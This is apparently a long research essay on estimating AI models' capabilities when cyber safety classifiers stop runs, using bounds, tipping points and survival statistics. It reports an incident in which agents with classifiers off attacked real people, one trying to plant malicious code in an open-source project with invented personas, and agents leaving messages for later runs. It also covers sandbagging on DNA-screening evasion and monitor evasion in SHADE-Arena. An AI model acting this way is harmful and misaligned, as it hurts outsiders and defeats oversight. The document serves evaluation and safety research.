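The flags are realistic only if the agent has the released weights. The probe in Fable 5's cyber safeguard reads the model's activations, so it is specific to that model. When Anthropic put similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 for a public bug bounty, it had to train a new probe. A helpful-only version of Fable 5, with its refusal training removed, may have different activations, so the probe might flag it at different turns. It is safer to use the released weights to measure when flags occur and the helpful-only version to test ability separately.

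Saving the classifier's scores as well as its verdicts lets the evaluator work out new stopping points without repeating the runs if the developer later changes the threshold. After a larger change to the classifier, the developer can run the new version on the old transcripts, although a new probe also needs the activations from those runs.

A log-only run does not show what a fallback model would have achieved. To find out, the evaluator can save the conversation and the test environment at the first flag and continue from there twice, once with the original model and once with the fallback. Any systematic difference between the two continuations then comes from the change of model.

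Log-only runs also can't measure the outcome under attack, because attackers react to being blocked and a log-only run never blocks them. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, could take up to 400 turns with Fable 5 and could rewind the conversation after a block to try something else.

### How close ExploitBench comes to this design

The results in *ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026) are the closest published example. *ExploitBench* divides an attack into 16 milestones, from running the faulty line of code to taking full control of the target. Software checks each milestone, so the grading doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. For the advanced milestones, the checks repeat the attack with different random memory layouts, so an agent can't pass just by copying down a leaked address.

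Anthropic's system card gives outcomes for Mythos 5 with safeguards off and flag times for Fable 5's safeguards, but it doesn't say that the flags were log-only. The number of episodes suggests that they were, because the flag times cover 410 episodes, and Mythos 5's five attempts at each of the 41 vulnerabilities under two sets of conditions also total 410. Anthropic also introduces the cyber results as tests of Mythos 5 with safeguards off and says it doesn't report any for Fable 5. Anthropic most likely ran Fable 5's classifiers alongside the Mythos 5 episodes or over their transcripts afterwards. This is an inference, since a separate set of Fable 5 runs with the same design would also have had 410 episodes.

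In the plain condition, the agent gets a single uninterrupted attempt, while in the AutoNudge condition, the software tells an agent that stops early to keep trying. Anthropic's Opus 5 card shows that the 5.56 milestones published for Opus 4.8 come from AutoNudge, so they should be compared with Mythos 5's AutoNudge result of 10.75, not its plain result of 10.44.

| Model, safeguards off | Mean milestones, plain | Mean milestones, AutoNudge | Episodes with full control, both conditions |
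|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 10.44 | 10.75 | 132 of 410 |
| Opus 5 | 9.62 | 10.14 | 99 of 410 |
| Opus 4.8 | Not reported | 5.56 | 2 of 410 |

The counts of full control come from the Opus 5 card, which gives Mythos 5 a slightly higher AutoNudge average of 10.80. Nudging added about 0.3 milestones for Mythos 5 and 0.5 for Opus 5, so giving up early lowered these models' averages only slightly.

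The average number of milestones understates what the classifiers prevent. Opus 4.8 reached about half as many milestones as Mythos 5, but it took full control in only 0.5% of episodes, compared with 32% for Mythos 5. If the fallback brings Fable 5 down to Opus 4.8's level, the safeguards prevent nearly all of the most dangerous successes.

Anthropic appears to have the data to check this. The average flag came at turn 27 of 300, but the system card does not report how many milestones Mythos 5 had reached by then, which would indicate how much useful work was already done when Opus 4.8 took over. The spread of flag times also matters, because an average of 27 could combine many flags in the first few turns with some after turn 100.

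Safeguards can also distort comparisons between developers. Lee found a sharp split on ExploitBench between public models and private frontier models. Anthropic warns that its safeguards-off scores may not be comparable with leaderboard scores for other companies' models tested under deployed conditions. Classifiers and refusals could therefore account for some of the split, but they can't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, because Anthropic tested both with safeguards off.

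### What Terminal-Bench shows about the cost of a fallback

Anthropic ran both configurations of the model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% over 445 trials, five per task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and in 20.9% of its trials its classifiers flagged the work and Opus 4.8 took over the rest. Anthropic does not give the number of Fable 5 trials, but it was probably also 445, since 93 out of 445 is 20.9%.

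If the two configurations do equally well in trials without a flag, the whole gap comes from the flagged ones:

Loss per flagged trial = (88.0 − 84.3) / 0.209 = 17.7 percentage points

The assumption is fairly safe here. Until the first flag, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model doing the same thing, so the trials that Fable 5 finishes alone should go as well, on average, as the matching Mythos 5 trials. Scores on ordinary programming tests support this. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%.

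Random error is a bigger problem. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 445 + 0.843 × 0.157 / 445) = 0.023, or 2.3 points.

Dividing by 0.209 gives a standard error of about 11 points for the loss per flagged trial, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 39 points. The fallback may have lowered Fable 5's success rate on flagged trials by more than 33 percentage points or had no effect on it.

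The trials are not independent, because each task appears five times. For a conclusion about these 89 tasks only, the formula probably overstates the error, because an agent that always solves some tasks and always fails others gets nearly the same score each time. If differences between tasks account for half of the variance, the standard error falls to about 8 points and the interval becomes 2 to 33, which just excludes zero. For a conclusion about new tasks, the error could be larger than 11 points, because the 93 flagged trials may come from as few as 19 tasks, and a few unusual ones could produce the whole gap. Anthropic could calculate the correct standard error from its results for each task.

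Small differences in how someone runs the test also affect the score. Anthropic got 83% for GPT-5.5, while Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, got 81% with the same agent software and effort setting. That difference is more than half the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Opus 4.8's score offers another check. It scored 82.7% across all tasks, 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If it were also 5.3 points worse on the flagged trials, and switching models partway did no harm, Fable 5 should have scored about 86.9%. It scored 2.6 points less, a shortfall only slightly larger than the standard error of the gap. Mythos 5 may have an unusually large lead on the flagged tasks, or switching models partway may hurt performance, but chance could also explain the result.

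Continuing each flagged trial with both models would estimate the loss more precisely from the same number of flags. With 93 pairs and success rates of, say, 80% and 62%, the standard error of the loss would be about 6.5 points, even if the two outcomes in each pair were unrelated. Anthropic would need almost three times as many trials of each configuration to get the same precision by repeating the original comparison.

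### What can still hold the score down

A helpful-only version may differ from the released model in more than its willingness to help. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5 came from an earlier point in training, and the company did not directly compare its performance with the final model's. It expected the two to have broadly similar risk-relevant capabilities. That is plausible, and an evaluator can check it by giving both versions harmless tasks that need the same skills. If the helpful-only version does worse on those, its scores on dangerous tasks probably understate what the released model can do.

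Some reluctance can remain even after refusal training is removed. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, perhaps to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring. Anthropic looked for both in 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests: 1,700 from the helpful-only version on biology tasks, 500 from Mythos 5 on cyber tasks, and 240 from Mythos 5 on AI research tasks. Claude Mythos Preview scored each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate error or low effort, and a researcher read every one that scored above a low threshold.

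The researcher received nine transcripts. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then decided to make a proper attempt. In two, its reasoning showed that it had chosen not to try very hard to get dangerous DNA sequences past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. In the ninth, which was harmless, the model had only declined to game a benchmark.

Eight cases in 1,700 would lower an average biology score by less than half a point, even if each had turned a success into a failure. Anthropic adds that the model still did the work and was open about its answers' weaknesses. The company also based its main conclusions on harmless substitutes, such as the rice fungus exercise, where the model has no reason to hold back. These are good arguments about the overall result, but they are less reassuring about the screening task, where the clearest examples occurred. A score for that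 task alone could be noticeably too low.

The grader read transcripts, so it could also miss reluctance that the model did not express. Anthropic found in other tests that Mythos 5 can recognise an evaluation without saying so. The nine cases are therefore a minimum. None of the eight involving reluctance came from the cyber transcripts, which fits with Mythos 5's high scores on the cyber tests.

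The choice of prompt can affect a measured result more than refusals do. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model must complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that can read its reasoning. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded with the standard prompt, but it succeeded in 9.2% of attempts after an automated search for a better one. An evaluator who switched off every safeguard but kept the standard prompt would have concluded that the model had almost no such ability.

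### The danger of testing without safeguards

The classifiers also limit what an agent can do to the outside world during a test. On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff found that an agent with its cyber classifiers off had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent had invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

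AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went outside their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

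The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the classifiers to see the models' full ability. Both choices were common practice among evaluators. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task by the intended route, although others went out of bounds with correct instructions. Fable 5's classifiers would probably have stopped many of these runs early, judging by how often they flagged ExploitBench episodes.

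Incidents like this also make the measurements less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so their runs were no longer independent attempts, and a success in one could have depended on work done in another. A run with faulty instructions also doesn't measure ability at the intended task.

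AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported on October 1 that the institute had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during runs, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its evaluations. Containment matters more as agents improve. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had built.

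In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that covers tests in which evaluators reduce or disable a model's safeguards. It advises evaluators to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to give it few permissions and short-lived passwords, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards to contain an agent.

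Stronger containment can change what a test measures. An agent without internet access can't download the tools a real attacker would use, so its score may understate the risk. A local copy of the usual tools and reference material would restore some of that ability without putting outsiders at risk. The evaluator should define the estimand to include the tools and access the agent is allowed, along with the turn limit.

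Live monitoring can also bring back the original problem of interrupted runs. AISI planned monitors that could flag or block actions outside the scope of a test. If a monitor ends a run because the agent tried something the rules forbid, the evaluator can count the run as a failure to solve the task within those rules. If the monitor raised a false alarm, the outcome is unknown and the run is censored. The log therefore needs to record what the agent was trying to do as well as that the monitor stopped it.

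## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when only safeguarded runs exist

Most evaluators never get a copy of the model with its classifiers off. Vals AI, for example, had no unsafeguarded version of Fable 5.1 on which to repeat the 195 SRE Bench tasks that involved a fallback. An evaluator in this position can still work out the lowest and highest capability consistent with the results, and then see how much the range narrows under added assumptions.

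### Why the logs fit more than one explanation

This example uses the same 100 invented runs as the log-only example, but the classifier now actually stops runs. The evaluator sees 10 successes, 30 failures and 60 stops. Here are two accounts of what the agent would have done without the classifier.

| | Account A: would succeed | Account A: would fail | Account B: would succeed | Account B: would fail |
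|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 15 | 45 | 36 | 24 |
| Not stopped | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 46 | 54 |

In account A, stops are independent of outcomes, so the stopped runs would have succeeded 25% of the time, just like the others. In account B, the stopped runs would have succeeded 60% of the time, and the agent's capability is 46%. Both accounts produce the same log, as does any other split of the 60 stopped runs into would-be successes and failures. Another ten thousand runs would let the evaluator estimate the shares of successes, failures and stops more precisely, but wouldn't help them choose between the accounts.

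Recording the turn of every success and stop gives an evaluator more information, but the timing can't reveal whether the classifier stops the best runs. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. In the paper's example, animals are exposed to several causes of death. For each cause, there is an age at which the animal would die if that were the only risk, but researchers see only the earliest of these ages and the cause responsible. Whatever pattern of deaths they observe, a model in which the ages are independent of each other fits it perfectly.

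The proof builds that model from the observed rates. For an agent, the number of successes in each turn divided by the number of runs still going gives a hazard of success, and the same calculation for stops gives a hazard of stopping. Two independent processes with these hazards reproduce the observed successes and stops at every turn. Kaplan–Meier estimates the success curve in this model, so it always agrees with the data, even when its assumption of independence is false. Tsiatis noted that researchers often took satisfaction in such agreement, and warned that it doesn't confirm independence.

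The paper's worked example shows how large the error can be. With one of its sets of values, the probability that the first event comes after time *t* and the second after time *s* is

Pr(*T* > *t*, *C* > *s*) = exp(−0.1*t* − 0.2*s* − 0.02*ts*).

Here *T* is the time of success and *C* is the time of a stop. The last term makes them dependent: runs that would take longer to succeed tend to be stopped sooner. The true chance of success by time 10 is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. An otherwise correct calculation that assumes independence gives 1 − e⁻², or 86%, no matter how many runs there are.

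Tsiatis's proof uses only the times and types of ending. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which data on each subject's characteristics remove the identification problem. Their results apply to models in which those characteristics multiply the hazard or speed up time by a constant factor. An evaluator could use task difficulty as such a characteristic, but the estimate would then depend on the assumed form of the statistical model.

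### Worst-case bounds

The safest response is to make no assumption about the missing outcomes. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from an identity that holds for any set of runs:

Pr(success) = Pr(success | not stopped) × Pr(not stopped) + Pr(success | stopped) × Pr(stopped)

The evaluator can estimate every part of the agent's success rate without safeguards except Pr(success | stopped), the probability that the agent would have succeeded in a run that was stopped. That probability could be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent succeeds by itself in *s* of *n* runs and a classifier stops *k* others, its success rate without safeguards lies between *s*/*n* and (*s* + *k*)/*n*. The lower bound counts every stopped run as a failure, and the upper bound counts every one as a success. The bounds are *k*/*n* apart, which is the share of runs stopped.

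| Fable 5.1, tested by Vals AI | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks counted | 262 | 267 |
| Solved without a fallback | 28 | 211 |
| Stopped | 195 | 23 |
| Lower bound | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Upper bound | 85.1% | 87.6% |
| Width | 74.4 points | 8.6 points |

The Terminal-Bench bounds are narrow enough for most purposes. The SRE Bench bounds are nearly useless, but they accurately describe how little the runs show without an assumption. They are also sharp, meaning that the data are consistent with both ends and every value in between, so a better calculation cannot narrow them without more data or an added assumption.

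Bounds are valid only if the outcomes of the runs that the classifiers did not stop reflect what the model can do. If some of Fable 5.1's 39 unaided failures on SRE Bench were refusals by the model itself, the upper bound is too low for a version without refusal training.

Publishing only a blended score makes the bounds wider. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, with the fallback used on 9% of questions, but did not say how many of those Opus 4.8 got right. If Opus 4.8 got all of them right, Fable 5 answered 44% of all questions correctly by itself, and the bounds are 44% to 53%. If Opus 4.8 got none right, the bounds are 53% to 62%. The full range is therefore 44% to 62%, twice as wide as the share of questions stopped. Anthropic's own score for Mythos 5 without tools, 59.0%, falls within this range, though the two test setups may differ.

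GPQA Diamond allows a more direct check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives two Vals AI scores for Fable 5, 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without. The gap implies that the classifiers stopped at least 37.6% of the answers, so the lower bound is 55.6% and the upper bound is between 93.2% and 100%. Anthropic tested the same weights without the safeguards and got 94.1%, at or near the top of the range.

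If that figure also holds for Vals AI's setup, Fable 5 would have answered at least 87% of the stopped questions correctly. Counting stops as failures would then understate its ability by more than 38 points, and the midpoint of the bounds would understate it by at least 16 points. The bounds give no reason to think the midpoint is likelier than any other point, though evaluators sometimes use it as a best guess.

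Dropping the stopped questions would have given between 89% and 100%, depending on the exact number of stops. This is much closer to 94.1%. A plausible reason is that the classifiers stopped most of these short questions because of their subject, whether or not the model knew the answer. That reasoning does not apply to an agent stopped in the middle of an attack.

### Bounds that grow with the number of turns

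If capability means success within a given number of turns, the same bounds can be computed at each turn. The lower bound at turn *t* is the share of runs that have succeeded by then. The upper bound also counts every run that a classifier has stopped by then, as if each would otherwise have succeeded by turn *t*. Peterson published these bounds for event times in 1976.

Take the 200 invented runs from the life table of stop rates, and suppose that half of the runs that finished unaided were successes.

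| By turn | Successes so far | Stops so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 9 | 12 | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 14 | 72 | 7% | 43% |
| 40 | 24 | 92 | 12% | 58% |

The evaluator knows the agent's 20-turn capability to within 6 points, but its 40-turn capability only to within 46 points. An evaluator can therefore sometimes make a firm claim about a short horizon but not about a longer one. That claim may be of little use for a risk decision, though, because a real attacker would not give up after 20 turns.

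### Asking how the stopped runs would have gone

Narrower bounds require an assumption. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Manski also points out that the data can never contradict an assumption that concerns only the missing outcomes, so the case for such an assumption has to come from outside the data.

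The simplest assumption concerns *q*, the success rate that the stopped runs would have had without a stop. For Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench,

Unsafeguarded capability = (28 + 195*q*) / 262.

Each tenth added to *q* raises the result by 7.4 points.

| Assumption about the 195 stopped tasks | *q* | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 would have failed them all | 0 | 10.7% |
| It would have done as well as the fallback models did | 0.16 | 22.9% |
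| It would have done as well as on the tasks it finished alone | 0.42 | 41.8% |
| It would have solved just enough to reach half the benchmark | 0.53 | 50% |
| It would have solved them all | 1 | 85.1% |

The third row is what an evaluator assumes, often without noticing, by dropping the stopped tasks.

The fourth row is a tipping point. In a tipping-point analysis, researchers choose a conclusion, such as "the agent solves more than half the tasks", and work out how far an assumption would have to shift to overturn it. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which deals with questionnaires that patients fail to return, recommends this approach because it replaces the unanswerable question of why the data are missing with one that has a definite answer. Readers can then judge whether the tipping point is plausible.

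On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 would have scored above 80% if it had solved just 3 of the 23 stopped tasks (*q* = 0.13). The fallback models solved 16 of those 23. It would be very surprising if Fable 5.1 had solved fewer than 3, so the conclusion that it would have scored above 80% is secure, although its exact score is uncertain.

A drug trial for chronic lung disease shows how recovering a few missing outcomes can make a result much less sensitive to assumptions about the rest. *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial of Budesonide/Glycopyrrolate/Formoterol* compares deaths among patients on a three-drug inhaler with deaths among those on a two-drug one. In the original data, the difference would have lost statistical significance if the death rate among patients who left the three-drug group had been 6 to 7 times higher after they left than before. After the researchers retrieved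 more of the missing outcomes, leaving 30 patients unaccounted for, the rate would have had to be more than 227 times higher.

Stops of different kinds can have different values of *q*. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two-way tipping-point analyses, which vary two assumptions at once. An evaluator can do the same by splitting the stops into two groups by logged reason or timing and varying *q* separately for each. Suppose 100 of the 195 SRE Bench stops came at the prompt and 95 came later. If the agent would have solved 40% of the first group, it would need to solve 66% of the second to reach 50% on the benchmark.

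### Evidence about *q*

The best evidence comes from Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 and succeeded in 53.3% of its SRE Bench attempts when run without its cyber safeguards. For Fable 5.1 to reach that score, *q* would have to be 0.57, just above the tipping point of 0.53. It is therefore plausible that Fable 5.1 could solve more than half the tasks in Vals AI's setup, but if Mythos 5.1's different agent software and unlimited budget added more than 3.3 points to its score, the true figure for Fable 5.1 is below 50%.

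A *q* of 0.57 would also mean that Fable 5.1 was more likely to solve the tasks on which it was stopped than the ones it finished, where its success rate was 0.42. The classifiers may have tended to stop it on tasks that suited it or in runs that were going well. The larger budget may also have inflated the 0.57.

Results from other models can help account for differences in task difficulty. In an earlier invented example, a reference model solved 45% of the tasks where the classifiers never stopped the tested agent and 20% of those where they did. If the tested agent solved 60% of the first group, reducing its success rate by the same proportion gives a *q* of 27%. Scaling the odds of success instead gives 31%. Both estimates assume that the stopped tasks are harder to the same degree for both models, and neither accounts for any tendency of the classifiers to stop the better runs on a given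 task.

Earlier versions of the model can also guide the choice of *q*, but they are less reliable when the tested ability is improving quickly. On the easier part of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Anthropic reports 82.6% for Mythos Preview and 83.9% for Mythos 5. On the hard part, the scores were 29.6% and 46.1%. An evaluator who took *q* from the older model would have been nearly right on the easier part but more than a third too low on the hard part.

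An agent's progress before a refusal helps estimate its ability only if the run lasted long enough for it to make some. In LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, some runs ended in near-instant refusals, which leave no progress to assess. Others ended mid-analysis, typically after four commands. Those commands may show whether the agent had opened the right file, but they rarely show whether it would have reached the right answer.

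A language model could also read each stopped transcript and predict the outcome. In *Partial Identification under Missing Data Using Weak Shadow Variables from Pretrained Models*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) use model predictions in a similar problem, where people with strong opinions are more likely to leave feedback. They aim for bounds rather than a single estimate. This is sensible for agents too, because a predictor that is too optimistic about promising attacks would err most on the runs that a cyber classifier stops.

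Sometimes the evaluator has good reason to think that some stops were unrelated to whether the agent would have succeeded. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* develops bounds for this situation. For example, suppose half of the SRE Bench stops were false alarms on tasks no different from the ones Fable 5.1 finished. If that half has the observed success rate of 41.8% and the other half could have any success rate, the bounds narrow from 10.7–85.1% to 26.2–63.5%. Reviewing a random sample of flags could help estimate the share of false alarms, but false alarms can still be related to success, for example if the classifier wrongly flags harmless work mainly when the work is skilful.

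### The fallback score as a floor

Statisticians often fill in missing drug trial results using data from the control group, which is called reference-based imputation. *Analysis of longitudinal trials with protocol deviation* (Carpenter, Roger and Kenward, 2013) sets out several ways of doing this. Suppose a patient improves on a new drug for three months and then leaves the trial. "Jump to reference" fills in the later months as if the patient had moved to the control group and lost the drug's benefit. "Copy increments in reference" assumes the patient keeps the benefit gained so far and then changes at the control group's pace.

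*A causal modelling framework for reference-based imputation and tipping point analysis* (2017) shows that reference-based imputation rules differ in how much of the drug's effect they assume persists after the patient stops taking it. A researcher can then vary that amount to find a tipping point, where the trial's conclusion changes.

Using a fallback model puts this kind of assumption into practice, because the evaluator observes what a weaker model does after the stop. If Opus restarts the task from scratch, this is a jump to reference. If it inherits the files and the conversation, as in most agent runs, this is closer to copying increments, because the stronger model's progress is kept.

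Having the fallback model take over a stopped run has an advantage over filling in the fallback's average score, because the model attempts the actual task from the point where the run stopped. An evaluator who gave every stopped run Opus 4.8's average benchmark score would ignore the possibility that the stopped tasks are unusually hard or easy. Seaman, White and Leacy (2014), in *Comment on "Analysis of Longitudinal Trials With Protocol Deviations"*, object to a similar mistake in the method of Carpenter and colleagues, which they say implicitly treats leaving the trial as uninformative.

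The fallback score is a lower bound on unsafeguarded capability, provided that the stronger model would have succeeded on at least as many of the stopped runs as the fallback did. It could still fail some runs that the fallback passed. Under this condition, the bounds become 22.9% to 85.1% on SRE Bench and 85.0% to 87.6% on Terminal-Bench.

Anthropic's results for the first pair of models allow several checks. The table's GPQA floor is Vals AI's score for Fable 5 with the fallback, and its Terminal-Bench floor is Anthropic's score for the same setup. The other two floors are Opus 4.8's scores, because the classifiers flag nearly all the work in those tests.

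| Test | Floor | Same weights without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.2% | 94.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| ProgramBench, hidden tests passed | 79–88% | 84–93% |
| ExploitBench, milestones out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.75 |

The ranges for ProgramBench cover one to five episodes of work per task. Without the fallback, Fable 5 runs alone would have given worst-case bounds of 0 to 100% there, so the floor of 79–88% is a large improvement.

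The lower bound held in all four tests, but it was least informative on ExploitBench, where the model was most dangerous. A score with the fallback on is close to the new model's true score when the fallback model has similar abilities, but developers add classifiers mainly where the new model is much stronger. A low score with the fallback on is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe without classifiers.

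The condition can fail because an agent that has spent 50 turns on a bad idea may be stuck, while a new model looks at the same files afresh and finds the answer. Giving the fallback a new budget adds to its advantage. An evaluator can test the condition by handing some unflagged runs to the fallback at similar points and checking whether the switch ever helps. If the fallback refuses some of the work, as Opus 5 does in biology, the floor may still be valid but will be lower than necessary.

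### Assumptions about timing

A single *q* is enough to estimate the success rate at a fixed turn limit. To estimate the whole curve of success by turn, the evaluator also has to assume when the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, use a ratio called ρ. For agents, ρ would be the hazard of success at a given turn for runs a classifier has already stopped, had they continued, divided by the hazard at that turn for runs still going. If ρ is 1, the result is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Peterson's bounds come from the two extremes, where the stopped runs would never have succeeded (ρ is 0) or would have succeeded immediately (ρ is infinite).

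One application of this method used data from 167 men with prostate cancer who died of cardiovascular causes. It counted the 113 deaths from heart attacks as events and the 54 from strokes or lung clots as censoring. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival at 51 months was 31%. Peterson's bounds were 17% and 43%, and varying ρ between ½ and 2 gave a range of 26% to 36%. That range for ρ would probably be too narrow for a cyber agent if the classifier mostly stops runs that have already found a vulnerability.

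Another way to describe the dependence between *T* and *C* is with a copula, a function that joins their separate distributions into a joint one. Zheng and Klein, who introduced their estimator in *Estimates of marginal survival for dependent competing risks* (1995), showed that knowing the copula is enough to recover the distribution of *T* from censored data. With the independence copula, their estimate is exactly the Kaplan–Meier estimate, according to *Estimating Copula and Test of Independence based on a generalized framework* (2013).

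Researchers usually express the strength of the dependence as Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. For two runs picked at random, τ is the probability that the one that would succeed sooner would also be stopped sooner, minus the probability that it wouldn't. If success and stopping times are independent, τ is 0. A τ of 0.5 means that the order of success matches the order of stopping for 75% of pairs, so the classifier tends to stop the fastest runs first.

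Suppose that after 100 turns, 20 of 100 invented runs have succeeded, a classifier has stopped 60, and 20 are still going. Suppose also that there were three stops for every success throughout. With a common choice called the Clayton copula, the estimated share of runs that would have succeeded by then is

1 − [1 + *p*(*r*^−θ − 1)]^(−1/θ), where θ = 2τ / (1 − τ).

Here *r* is the share still running (0.2) and *p* is the share of endings that were successes (0.25).

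| Kendall's τ | Estimated success by turn 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 33% |
| 0.25 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 75% |

Peterson's bounds for these runs are 20% and 80%. The estimate approaches 80% as τ approaches 1, and it would fall below 33% if τ were negative.

The evaluator still has to choose τ without help from the data. *The C-index illusion* (2026) has the same problem with hard drive failure records from the storage company Backblaze, and repeats its calculations for values of τ from 0 to 0.75, the strongest dependence that an earlier paper had tested. Trying a range of values is reasonable, but a limit borrowed from another study isn't evidence about a particular safety classifier. The type of copula also matters, because two copulas with the same τ can give different answers.

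Many agent runs would never succeed, however long they lasted. Medical statisticians have models for a similar problem, since some patients are cured and never relapse. *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models* (2024) combines such a model with a copula and estimates τ, the dependence between event and censoring times, from the data by assuming specific forms for the distributions. Even with these assumptions, τ is the hardest parameter to estimate.

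A classifier may also fire on the same turn in which an exploit works. Ordinary continuous models give such ties zero probability. *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring* (2026) discusses models in which one shock can cause both events at once, which may suit a classifier that reacts to the finished attack. For a single benchmark score, though, *q* is usually the better choice, because engineers and security experts can argue about how often stopped runs would have succeeded, but few have any intuition for a Clayton copula.

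### Adding sampling error

Bounds computed from a few hundred runs are themselves estimates, so each needs a margin for sampling error. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that the standard 95% margin, 1.96 standard errors outside each bound, covers the entire range between the true bounds with 95% probability, which is more than most people need. If the bounds are well apart, the true capability can be close to only one of them, so the interval can miss it on only one side. A margin of 1.645 standard errors is then enough to cover the true capability with 95% probability.

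For each bound *b*, the standard error is √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*), treating the runs as independent.

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | 10.7–85.1% | 79.0–87.6% |
| 95% interval for the true capability | 7.5–88.7% | 74.9–91.0% |
| Width due to stops | 74.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Width due to sampling | 6.8 points | 7.4 points |

If the bounds are close together, 1.645 is too small because the interval could miss the true value on either side. Imbens and Manski give a formula that gradually raises the multiplier to 1.96 as the share of missing outcomes falls to zero. Without this correction, an evaluator could get a shorter interval by losing a few outcomes than by observing them all. The Terminal-Bench bounds are more than three standard errors apart, so the correction is negligible here. Repeated attempts at the same tasks are a bigger concern because they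 make the independence assumption doubtful.

More runs would noticeably narrow the interval on Terminal-Bench, but on SRE Bench ten times as many would narrow it only from 81 points to about 77. The evaluator would learn much more by asking Anthropic to rerun a small random sample of the stopped tasks with the classifiers off. If 15 of 30 succeeded, a 95% interval for *q* would run from 33% to 67%. Applying that interval to all 195 stopped tasks would put Fable 5.1's capability on SRE Bench between about 35% and 60%.

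## Reweighting and modelling the runs that were stopped

An evaluator who can't get the stopped tasks rerun can base an estimate on completed runs that resemble them. Inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW) gives each completed run more weight the more likely the classifier was to stop runs like it. If the classifier stopped nine out of ten runs of a certain kind, the one that finished counts as ten.

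Robins and Rotnitzky set out the method in 1992. Robins and Finkelstein applied it in *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial* (2000) to a trial in which many patients switched to the other treatment or stopped treatment. They treated each patient as censored at the first such change and gave extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on their treatment. The weighted data gave evidence that Bactrim, an antibiotic, helped patients live longer.

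When a fallback model finishes a run, the handover is like a patient switching drugs during a trial. In ALTA-1L, a trial of the lung cancer drug brigatinib, patients in the control group could move to brigatinib when their cancer progressed. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* describes how analysts censor patients at the switch and give more weight to similar control patients who have not switched. To estimate what Fable 5.1 could do by itself, an evaluator would likewise cut each run at the handover and ignore the fallback model's result.

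### From stop probabilities to weights

Let *p*(*k*) be the hazard of a stop in turn *k*, given the run's recorded history. A run that finishes after *K* turns gets the weight

*W* = 1 / [(1 − *p*(1)) × (1 − *p*(2)) × … × (1 − *p*(*K*))].

The product in the denominator is the chance that a run gets through all *K* turns without a stop. If a run has three turns, with a 10%, 20% and 50% chance of a stop, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the weight is about 2.8. The estimated unsafeguarded capability is the total weight of the successful runs divided by the total weight of all completed runs.

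The evaluator has to estimate *p*(*k*) from the logs. The usual method is pooled logistic regression, which Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025) use in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*. To apply it to agents, the evaluator makes a table with one row for every turn of every run, marks the rows in which a stop occurred, and fits a model that predicts stops from the turn number, the kind of task and the agent's progress so far. The estimated stop hazard can then differ from run to run. Xuan and colleagues fit a separate model for each arm of a trial, because patients in different arms may leave for different reasons. An evaluator should likewise fit a separate model for each agent and each version of its classifiers.

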